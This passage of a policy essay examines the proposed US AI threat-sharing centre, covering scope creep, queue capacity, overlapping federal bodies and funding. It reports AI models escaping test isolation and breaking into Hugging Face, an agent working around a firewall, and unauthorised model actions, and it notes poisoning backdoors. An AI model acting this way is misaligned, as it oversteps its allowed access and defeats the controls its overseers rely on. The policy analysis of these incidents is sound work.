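# Obstacles facing a government-run AI threat-sharing body: scope, funding, privacy and the view beyond one country's borders

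## What is a government-run AI threat-sharing body, and what has the United States built so far?

An AI threat-sharing body collects warnings about threats involving AI from its members, analyses them and sends the useful findings back out. The members would be companies that build AI models, operators of infrastructure such as banks, power grids and hospitals, and government security agencies. Their warnings may concern people who misuse AI (a criminal who has a model write malicious software), attacks on AI systems (a spy who steals a model's parameters), or AI systems that act against their instructions. American industries have run similar organisations for ordinary cybersecurity, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), since the late 1990s. In July 2025 the US government proposed one for AI. As far as the public record shows, it has not opened that centre, though it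 has since launched several other bodies with related tasks.

An incident in July 2026 shows why officials want such a channel. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing and downloading AI models, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Hugging Face separately reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials. Records of the attack were split between OpenAI, whose models carried it out, and Hugging Face, the victim. OpenAI and other AI firms later disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had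 found them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

The developer may also be the first to notice deliberate misuse. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described a cyberattack in which people acted only as strategic supervisors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected it through internal monitoring, so a private company held the first evidence. CNAS also cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 87 percent of executives picked AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of the past year. The survey measured executives' concerns rather than the number of attacks.

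### How an ISAC works

According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, an ISAC is a central hub where the owners and operators of a key sector, such as water, finance or healthcare, share data. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to set up these hubs, and financial firms founded the first a year later.

Suppose a bank's security staff notice a run of emails that imitate the bank's IT department and lead to a fake login page. They pull out the technical details (the sending server, the address of the fake page, a fingerprint of the attached file) and report them to the ISAC through a members' portal or an automatic feed. They also attach a label that sets how widely the ISAC may share the report, usually under the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

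Analysts at the ISAC compare the report with what other members have sent. One fake page may be an isolated case, but if three banks report pages on the same server within a day, a campaign is probably under way. The analysts remove the reporting bank's name, check that the address does not belong to an innocent business whose server the attackers have hijacked, and write a warning with advice on what to block. Every member receives the warning, including those not yet attacked. Members then search their own records for the address, and some find and report earlier intrusions they had missed.

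The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks, runs a faster version of this exchange. Companies and public bodies voluntarily swap threat data in real time through its Automated Indicator Sharing service. CISA lists detecting personal information in cybersecurity data among its uses of AI, which suggests that even short technical reports can contain private details.

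Reporting a threat requires staff time and legal fees and may embarrass the member that does it, while most of the benefit goes to others. Each member therefore has some reason to read the warnings and send none. Anonymity makes reporting less burdensome, and staying silent is more awkward in a small group whose security staff know one another.

Most ISACs are private non-profit organisations that belong to their industry. Member companies sit on the board, and membership fees pay for the analysts. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, is also run by a non-profit, the Center for Internet Security, but federal money supported it for years. State and local governments have had to take on more of their own cyber defence since that federal support changed, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Existing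 centres have already begun to work with AI developers without a new federal body. In the Center's pilot, participants use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first.

When a government runs the centre, taxes replace membership fees, so the budget depends on legislators rather than on whether members find the service worth paying for. The analysts can use intelligence that no private group holds, and the government can send a warning to many sectors in a day. But the government also employs regulators and prosecutors, so a company that would tell its competitors' security teams about an embarrassing failure may hesitate to tell the government. Its lawyers will want to know who else can read the report and for what purpose.

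### What members would pass on

Much of an ISAC's daily traffic consists of threat indicators, which are pieces of technical data that help others recognise an attack, such as the internet address of a server that distributes malicious files. An indicator is short, a computer can check it against millions of records, and it seldom reveals much about the company that found it. CISA accepts indicators through a public submission form linked from its *Information Sharing and Awareness* page.

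Warnings about AI often need more detailed evidence, such as a chat log, which is the stored record of what a user typed to an AI model and what it answered, including any actions it took. Over one evening, a user might ask a model to list the staff of a hospital's billing department, draft an email in the finance director's style and build a copy of the hospital's login page. Each request might come from a consultant running a security exercise. An analyst needs the whole sequence to judge the user's intent, but it also contains the names of the hospital's staff, details about the user and whatever else the user discussed that evening.

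A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, often hidden from the user. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might be told to stay inside a test network. If its trace contains the line "the firewall blocks this route, so try the backup server's password", investigators have evidence that the model detected the restriction and worked around it. A list of the agent's actions alone would not show whether it had done so or had left by accident because the network was badly configured.

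### The AI-ISAC plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025, recommended creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information and intelligence about AI security threats across the critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, and with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The plan also recommended that Homeland Security issue guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and that federal agencies share the AI vulnerabilities they already know about, through existing channels where possible.

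As Cybersecurity Dive pointed out, the centre would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, a choice that reflects the government's view that AI security affects all sectors. The members of a banking ISAC run similar systems, answer to similar regulators and fear similar criminals. An AI-ISAC would bring together a handful of companies that build models and thousands of organisations that only use them. The builders hold most of the evidence about misuse, while the users suffer most of the attacks. The same analysts would have to write different warnings for each group. A water utility can act on "block this address", whereas a model developer can act on "users are getting past your safeguards in this way".

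Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to help AI companies exchange threat information and brief the government on what they find. Agencies could then alert businesses and infrastructure operators to sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Administration officials have not published a design that would confirm this.

The fullest official update came on February 3, 2026, when Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told an industry conference that the administration was committed to the AI-ISAC and wanted "to get that relationship right". He told reporters afterwards that a "pre-decisional memo" containing a couple of options was still moving through the agencies, with no timeline for a launch. "Pre-decisional" means that officials had not yet settled on a policy. US agencies can generally withhold such papers from public-records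 requests, so outsiders could not compare the options. Andersen told Nextgov that the choice was about how to balance government and industry leadership. So although the Action Plan had named a department to lead the AI-ISAC, officials had not yet decided how far the government would run it.

Andersen also said the government was taking time because it did not want to build something too similar to what private companies already had, and because it wanted a design good enough that the industry would not feel the need for "a separate, parallel group" later. In March 2026 CNAS still described the centre as something the Action Plan calls for, and no launch appears to have been publicly announced by early December 2026.

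A private group also calls itself AI-ISAC. *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) advertised the group's launch with a webinar in October 2025. In its response, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the information technology sector's existing ISAC, IT-ISAC, welcomed the administration's interest in threat sharing but preferred to have existing ISACs do it.

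### The other federal bodies

While the memo circulated, the government assigned parts of the same work elsewhere. The table includes the AI-ISAC for comparison.

| Date | Body or order | Lead | Formal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021; AI playbook January 14, 2025 | Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) | CISA | Plan cyber defence with industry; the playbook covers voluntary reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
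| June 2025, under its present name | CAISI | Commerce Department | Test frontier models under voluntary agreements |
| July 23, 2025 | AI-ISAC (proposed) | Homeland Security | Share AI security threat information across infrastructure sectors |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, Defense, Homeland Security | Create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a voluntary scheme for early access to frontier models |
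| July 14, 2026 | Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and Defense | Receive, check and rank reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs |
| October 4, 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Director of National Intelligence | Report on AI's risks and the federal role; build a warning system for AI developers |

The JCDC, in which companies, federal agencies and international partners work together, comes closest to an ISAC for AI. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how JCDC partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It also lists the legal protections for those who share and describes what CISA will do with the reports it receives (CISA, 2025). The playbook is marked TLP:CLEAR under the Traffic Light Protocol, so anyone may read it, including companies outside the collaborative.

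CISA has since gained a more flexible framework for bringing companies into discussions, called ANCHOR-CI. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that it lets the agency call meetings on new cyber threats at short notice and lets the director add individual companies to existing infrastructure sectors. The second power matters for AI because a new sector is hard to create. An executive who had worked on the question for space systems told CyberScoop that every part of government has to agree on which agency is in charge. A CISA director could instead add a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, to an existing sector.

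CAISI works at an earlier stage, on models rather than attacks. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. These tests can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but the government still needs a report from the developer or the victim to learn that someone is using it for one.

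President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order may not be read as making this a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that a federal store of sensitive model details and threat data would itself attract attackers. The second warning applies equally to a threat-sharing body, because its files would describe which attacks had worked.

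The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, which became Gold Eagle. The order covers only software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for them, confirm that they are real, and get repairs distributed in a sensible order. The Congressional Research Service described its role more broadly, as centralising information on AI-related "vulnerabilities and threats". A report that a customer has been using a chatbot to plan a break-in, or that an agent has ignored its instructions, doesn't describe a software flaw and so has no obvious place in the clearinghouse.

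Gold Eagle's process still resembles the ISAC cycle. The clearinghouse receives vulnerability reports generated by AI tools and uses frontier AI models to sort them and remove duplicates. It then sends selected reports to VINCE, a web platform where the finder of a flaw, the software's maker and a neutral coordinator work out a repair before they publish the details. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such disclosures since 1988 and has run VINCE since 2020, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates. The coordination stage is therefore proven, while the AI-assisted sorting is new. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) promised repairs "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no count of reports received or flaws fixed. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates found that the administration had not yet issued guidance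 on how companies could take part or how confidential their submissions would be.

The newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, has the widest brief. President Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, and its name comes from his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Trump did not say what powers the group would have (Afreen, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its members also include the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility, according to Semafor's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

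The work period began on October 15, when the task force adopted its charter, and should end in mid-February 2027. At that meeting, the members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

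Michael has the important assignment for threat sharing, which is to build a system through which AI developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems, as The Next Web reported in *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026). The leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", although the October meeting did not cover new laws or rules. By November 12, Michael had reported progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The members also discussed how to persuade infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, but adopted nothing. Public accounts of the developers' system describe warnings going to the government, but they do not yet mention turning those warnings into something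 other participants can use, which is an ISAC's purpose.

The task force has three subcommittees, which deal with incident reporting and response, infrastructure operators, and law enforcement, EconoTimes reported. A company considering filing a report will notice that the group designing the reporting system also has a law enforcement subcommittee.

Public descriptions of these efforts left out CISA, although the agency exchanges threat data with industry every day and has a formal role in Gold Eagle. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the task force. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported that public discussion of the group still omitted the agency. CISA staff may be contributing out of public view. But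 the department that the Action Plan chose to lead the AI-ISAC would presumably rely on CISA to build it, and by November the visible work on incident reporting had moved to a Defense Department official.

A working AI threat-sharing body still faces four obstacles. First, a mandate as broad as "AI security" invites mission creep, in which a body gradually takes on tasks outside the purpose it was staffed for, and several agencies are already responsible for overlapping parts of the job. Second, funding may not last, because a government-run body depends on budgets that can change from year to year and on agencies such as CISA, which has already lost many of its staff. Third, companies hesitate to share chat logs and reasoning traces, which can expose their users and their own secrets, and the 2015 law that protects some kinds of cyber threat sharing expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress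 extends it. Fourth, agencies in one country cannot observe attacks that run on foreign AI services or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor them.

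## Why does a broad security mandate pull such a body off course?

The Action Plan directed the AI-ISAC to share threats to AI security with the critical infrastructure sectors, but did not specify which reports the centre should turn away. Stolen model parameters plainly belong. A faked recording of a governor, a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen and a billing agent that deletes a hospital's records could each count as a threat to AI security, depending on how one reads the phrase. The people who run the centre would have to decide case by case, and most of the pressure on them would be to accept such reports.

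### How tasks accumulate

Mission creep usually happens through requests that are hard to refuse, rather than through a decision to change an organisation's purpose. Suppose the AI-ISAC opens with ten analysts who work on attacks against AI systems. A faked recording of a governor spreads a week before an election, and legislators demand to know which agency is dealing with it. They turn to the centre because it has "AI" in its name and direct contact with the developers. If the director refuses the job and a second recording does real damage, the refusal will be front-page news. If the director accepts, two analysts move to the new work and reports of stolen models take a day longer to process, which hardly anyone outside the centre will notice. Accepting each such request is safer for the director, even when accepting all of them is bad for the centre.

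The requests such a body receives come from crises. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that, a month after President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the Justice Department set up its own AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and act as its main link to the White House group. Recent events also shape what a new body works on. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That incident involved no criminal user or software flaw, so it fits poorly into the older categories of cyber reporting.

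The problem is worse if the agency hosting the centre has many other duties. CISA, the likely host, already protects civilian federal networks and advises infrastructure operators. The June order made it jointly responsible, with the Treasury and the National Security Agency, for setting up a classified process to test frontier models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The same order calls for getting AI-enabled defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and CISA took on that work after more than a thousand employees had left. An AI-ISAC inside the agency would compete with all of this for the same few specialists, and during a major intrusion managers would reasonably borrow the centre's analysts.

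A voluntary threat-sharing body usually has no rule for refusing work. A court can dismiss a case outside its jurisdiction, and people accept that as normal. But a threat-sharing body depends on companies choosing to report, so turning away one report seems likely to discourage the next. Staff therefore accept doubtful cases as well.

### What a crowded queue costs

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why a few extra tasks can do so much harm. Suppose a team works around the clock, closes up to 100 reports a day on average and handles them in the order they arrive. Reports arrive at random, and some take far longer than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, a report takes an average of 1/(100 − arrivals) days from arrival to closure, where "arrivals" is the average number of reports received per day.

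| Reports arriving per day | Mean time until a report is closed |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours |
| 95 | 4.8 hours |
| 99 | 24 hours |
| 120 | No stable mean: the backlog grows by 20 reports a day |

Going from 80 reports a day to 95 raises the workload by less than a fifth but makes the wait four times as long, because random arrivals come in clusters. A team clears a cluster with its spare capacity, which is 20 reports a day in the first row and only one a day in the third. Analysts cannot save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. At 120 arrivals a day, the backlog after a month is 600 reports, so a warning that comes in on day 30 waits six days, and by then the attackers may have abandoned the server it describes.

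Real teams sort reports by urgency, work overtime and throw out weak reports early, so their waits would not match the table. But in many kinds of queue, delays grow slowly and then very suddenly as a team nears its limit, so a director who adds one small task at a time gets little warning.

AI has also made it easy to fill a queue with false reports. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes a batch of 55 vulnerability reports that came from a single source within days. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of them, yet they reached the US government's official vulnerability database, and one of the batch carried the maximum severity score of 10. Disproving a fake report takes much longer than the seconds needed to generate it. Some specialists think this problem is fading. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm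 Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 that worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had learned to use the newest models to separate real flaws from invented ones. If so, the bottleneck becomes acting on a growing number of genuine reports. Nick Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called that month for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

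A report can also get stuck because nobody knows who should handle it. Access keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability disclosure firm Luta Security, blamed missing procedures for routing and escalating reports, a problem that more analysts would not have fixed.

In June 2024, soon after a bipartisan group of senators had suggested that Congress look into an ISAC for AI, researchers worried that a team fielding reports on every kind of AI risk might receive so many that it became too slow to be useful. They had just designed a government office to receive reports of dual-use capabilities, meaning model skills that could help attackers as well as defenders, such as finding software flaws or designing proteins. Their office would have had 15 staff for 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten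 companies, which is about three reports a day at the upper end.

The same researchers warned that vague definitions distort reporting. Some companies send too much because they fear liability for leaving something out, while others hold back because they cannot tell whether the legal protections cover what they have. No AI-ISAC has existed to test this forecast, but the experience of vulnerability databases since then has been consistent with it.

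### What should be inside the scope?

Three disagreements about scope keep coming up, and each affects who joins, which experts the body hires and how many reports it gets.

One question is whether the body should serve companies that build AI or operators that use it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that Homeland Security set up an AI-ISAC in which frontier developers and national security agencies exchange threat intelligence. They are concerned about tampering, such as an attacker planting malicious text in public code repositories in the hope that a developer will train a model on it. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 such documents were enough to give models of various sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase switches on. A developer that finds planted documents could send competitors a list so that they can filter them out before their next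 training run. The list would be of no use to a water utility, which needs network addresses to block.

Others would bring AI developers into the existing system for protecting critical infrastructure. A report covered by Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, urges the government to make AI a sector of its own, with CISA as lead agency for protecting models and data centres. The designation would give AI companies access to a range of federal services, but it would also make CISA responsible for another sector. The Super Intelligence Force has so far avoided choosing between AI developers and infrastructure operators. It hopes to hear from banks, energy companies and emergency services as well as developers, EconoTimes reported.

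The second disagreement concerns weapons. A cyber-only body can send a warning to thousands of members, since the address of a malicious server is useful only to defenders. But a report on how to phrase questions so that a model helps with a pathogen is itself dangerous, so only a few people should see it. Checking such a report may require a secure laboratory and staff with security clearances. In one of the 2024 researchers' examples, a defence or health agency tests whether a biological design tool's output is hazardous, a task outside a network analyst's expertise. The argument for including biology is that the same monitoring team at a developer sees both would-be hackers and would-be poisoners, and a single jailbreak may help both. The White House group has opted for the broader scope, since the study it commissioned covers biosecurity as well as cybersecurity.

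Finally, cybersecurity is hard to separate from AI safety when an AI acts against its instructions. CISA's 2025 playbook covers the cybersecurity of AI systems but leaves out AI safety, the field concerned with harm from a model's own behaviour. That limit was sensible for an agency of network defenders in January 2025, but it would be hard to apply to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's report would fall within the playbook because it suffered an ordinary intrusion, but OpenAI's evidence about why its models broke in would fall largely outside. Banerjee and Aarne's list of actors who might tamper with a model also mixes the two fields, since it includes misaligned AI agents alongside spies, insiders and terrorists.

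### Fusion centers and CISA's election work

The Department of Homeland Security has faced this problem before with fusion centers, which states and cities set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In these offices, police, federal officers and sometimes companies pool intelligence. The department supported the centers with money and staff, mainly in the name of counterterrorism. In October 2012, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year inquiry into what that support had achieved.

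The investigators reviewed 610 draft intelligence reports that the centers produced over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. Homeland Security's own reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, often because the drafts contained nothing useful or might have broken privacy rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports the department published, 94 had some connection to terrorism, and much of the rest was about drugs and smuggling. More than a quarter of the 94 appeared to duplicate a faster channel run by the FBI. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. The department also could not say how much it had spent on the centers, and its estimates for the period since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

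Homeland Security called the findings out of date and misleading, and the objection has some force. The sample was a couple of years old when the findings were published, and the inquiry judged the reports centers sent to Washington, not the help they gave local police. But that local work helps explain the findings. State and local agencies ran the centers, had burglaries and drug cases to solve every day and seldom encountered a terrorist, so many centers came to describe their mission as "all crimes" or "all hazards". Each center was probably useful to its local area, but together they produced very little as a national system for detecting terrorism, which was how the department had justified the spending. An AI-ISAC could drift from its purpose in the same way if it spent its time on AI-written scam emails because members see those most.

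The second case shows that a small addition to a mandate can threaten the whole organisation. Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, after Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Protecting voting machines and voter rolls from hackers was clearly cyber work. Officials then reasoned that a false message about where or when to vote could also disrupt an election, and a small team began to work on foreign influence. When state and local officials spotted false claims around the 2018 and 2020 elections, CISA staff forwarded them to social media companies, which decided for themselves whether to remove the claims. In early 2021 the agency widened the team's remit from foreign influence to misleading information in general.

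Each step followed from the one before, and by the end CISA, a cybersecurity agency, was passing along complaints about what Americans had written. President Trump dismissed its director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs publicly vouched for the security of an election that Trump said was stolen. The agency had stopped forwarding posts by mid-2022. In June 2023, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused it of colluding with technology companies to censor Americans. Its defenders answered that it had only relayed information and could not order removals. In June 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the contacts between government and platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never ruled on whether the conduct was lawful.

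The political damage continued after the work ended. Senator Rand Paul, who became chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee in 2025, had said he would like to eliminate CISA, and the dispute contributed to a later Senate stalemate over the 2015 sharing law. Kristi Noem told senators at her confirmation hearing to lead Homeland Security that the agency had strayed far from its mission. The opposition also affected programmes unrelated to speech, such as the exchange of technical threat data.

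An AI threat-sharing body would meet this hazard early, because language models are good at persuasion. The 2024 researchers tentatively suggested CISA as the lead agency for model capabilities in "deception, persuasion, manipulation, and political strategy". The agency had the relevant experience on paper, but its history made it an especially poor choice for that task.

### Too many front doors

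Gold Eagle has a much narrower subject than the AI-ISAC, but experts still think it has promised too much. The White House said the clearinghouse would use the government's existing authorities and resources. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive interviewed specialists, whose expectations varied by task.

They saw little prospect of coordinating the search for software flaws. Moussouris said researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to the software's maintainers, so a more realistic aim would be to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans. They were more supportive of having the government set priorities. It knows which foreign services and criminal gangs are targeting which industries. It can use that knowledge, which private coordinators would struggle to match, to tell developers which flaws to fix first and infrastructure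 operators how to protect machines they cannot patch.

The main worry was capacity. Reports enter through VINCE, the platform at Carnegie Mellon, where the coordination centre's analysts handle them. Moussouris said the centre couldn't afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and without more of them reports could wait weeks or months. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. "Don't boil the ocean," Moussouris advised, adding that one organisation can handle only a small part of the full list of important software.

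Some of these critics have a stake. Alex Stamos, who said there was "no need for the government to step in here", is security chief at a company that sells AI coding security. Lorenc's Chainguard runs a vulnerability coordination project called Athena. IBM and Red Hat have started another, Lightwell, and the Linux Foundation has started a third, Akrites. Still, Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at Homeland Security, also found it unclear why the country needed a separate clearinghouse when it could put more resources into existing structures.

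Gold Eagle's leadership was also disputed. At launch the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). There was a case for putting the Treasury in charge, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Moussouris replied that software makers and researchers had spent decades building trust with the Carnegie Mellon centre and with CISA, and that the Treasury had neither those relationships nor the mission. In mid-August, CISA said in a fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

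The Super Intelligence Force has drawn a similar complaint. Geller reported that Trump said it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups. CISA already has the job of dealing with infrastructure organisations, and experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could have trouble working with them if it leaves the agency out. In a letter to the group's chairman that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on November 17, the signatories asked the group to bring in CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

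A bank might find an unauthorised AI agent inside customer accounts, running on an American company's model and let in by a flaw in a widely used login tool. The flaw should go to Gold Eagle, the intrusion could go to CISA's collaborative or the banking ISAC, and the theft is a matter for the Justice Department. The model's behaviour is relevant to CAISI and to the reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is building. Lorenc expects that for every vulnerability there will be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". The bank, busy protecting its customers, may well tell nobody in government. Companies were unsure whom to tell even before the newest bodies existed. In May 2026 an industry source told Axios that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know with whom to share threat intelligence (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as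 AI learned to hack*, 2026).

### The case for breadth, and three remedies

Supporters of a broad mandate could reply that the bank's trouble comes from having too many narrow bodies, and that one broad body would give it a single number to call. The Senate letter lists four problems that help their case: old and serious flaws that AI found in PHP, software behind millions of websites; AI agents that reached customers' bank accounts without permission, in some cases leaving the bank unable to tell whether the customer had sent them; a wave of data breaches in Japan; and a test in which a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. The letter concedes that the last finding does not establish deliberate malice. Gold Eagle's formal task covers only the first problem, but the four could be connected. For example, criminals could have used a PHP flaw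 to take over the agents that later reached the bank accounts, and analysts in separate offices would be slow to notice the link.

The argument for bringing all threat information together deserves respect, because US agencies held separate pieces of evidence about the September 11 hijackers and failed to connect them. Advocates of an AI Threat Fusion Center, one of the alternatives to the AI-ISAC, draw on similar reasoning. The original fusion centers were also justified this way, but their record suggests that putting everything in one building is not enough to produce the connections. Analysts need time to compare reports, and they have less of it when the body accepts everything.

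A written scope is the easiest remedy. Gold Eagle shows that naming a subject is not enough, since "software vulnerabilities" is a clear phrase but still covers far more than the available analysts can read. CISA's election work shows how an official can stretch a general term like "critical infrastructure" one reasonable step at a time. A useful scope would therefore list exclusions (what people say in public would be a good first entry) and set a daily limit on reports. It would also name the office that receives each excluded kind of report and set a deadline for passing it on, so that the bank could still call one number. Changing the list should require a public decision by someone above the director, so that the director does not have to refuse a senator alone. Host agencies can also cut their own duties. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*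 (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA's October strategy sets out a yearlong review of its services and a sharper focus on threats to critical infrastructure. The results will not be complete before autumn 2027.

A ring-fenced team, whose members the host may not reassign, protects the work from the host's other emergencies, but the queue model shows that it is slower on ordinary days. If the team that can close 100 reports a day and receives 80 is split into an AI team and a general team, each able to close 50 and receiving 40, the mean time to close a report doubles from 1.2 hours to 2.4, because neither team can help the other through a busy spell. If a crisis then raises the general team's arrivals to 70 a day, the AI team still needs 2.4 hours. A combined team would receive 110 reports a day with capacity for 100, and every report, including those about AI, would wait in a growing backlog.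 A protected team is therefore much safer in a crisis, when warnings matter most. The protection has to be legally binding, however, or the host will reassign the team in the next emergency.

Under staged expansion, the body would start small and add subjects only once it could handle those it already had. Moussouris advised Gold Eagle to record a baseline now so that people can later judge whether it helped. The same approach would give each stage a test, such as how long members wait for a first answer and how many warnings led a recipient to block or repair something. The weakness is that a crisis can involve a subject the body has not yet added. If the first stage covered only human attackers, the July incident would have fallen outside it, and within weeks of opening the director would have had to choose between refusing and improvising.

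The first stage would probably work better if its scope were defined by one effect, unauthorised access to a computer system. An analyst can recognise such access before anyone knows whether a criminal, a foreign service or a badly controlled model was responsible. This scope would cover the OpenAI breakout, the agents in bank accounts and the theft of a model's parameters. It would exclude pathogens, faked recordings and probably the visa applications, and some of those omissions would be harmful. Ten analysts could plausibly handle the remaining work.

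## What happens when the money is uncertain?

Even a centre with a narrow scope needs its analysts to stay for years, and the US government mostly pays for such work one year at a time. Officials have not published a budget for the AI-ISAC, so the best guide to what it could expect is the recent experience of CISA, CAISI and an existing ISAC that relied on federal money until 2025.

### How federal money arrives

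Congress usually has to act twice to fund a programme. An authorisation law creates the programme and may cap its spending, but the money comes from an appropriation, which Congress passes for each fiscal year beginning on October 1. The amounts lawmakers discuss at the authorisation stage can be far from what an agency receives. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft bill that would authorise $100 million for CAISI. When lawmakers tried to get closer to that figure in a separate bill, a House procedural rule limited them to $20 million. The fiscal 2026 appropriation, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave CAISI "up to" $10 million, so it could receive less.

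The budget process is also slow. In June 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, was already preparing its fiscal 2028 request while Congress was still working on fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A centre that realised that month it needed five more analysts would normally wait until October 2027 for the money.

When Congress misses the October deadline, it can pass a stopgap bill, which generally lets agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate but not start new activities. An existing centre can therefore carry on, but one that has not opened may have to wait unless its host can find the money in an existing programme. The current stopgap and the 2015 sharing law both expire on December 11, 2026.

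Without a stopgap, the government shuts down. Agencies send home everyone whose work does not protect life or property, and the law bars those employees from volunteering. For the shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 and lasted 43 days, Homeland Security planned to keep 889 of CISA's roughly 2,540 employees at work.

CISA can lose its funding over a dispute unrelated to cybersecurity, because the same bill funds immigration enforcement. *Homeland Security*, the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary of the $64.2 billion bill for fiscal 2026, opens with deportation funding, detention beds and the Border Patrol. In February 2026, a dispute over immigration enforcement led to another lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding.

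### Why sharing is hard to restart

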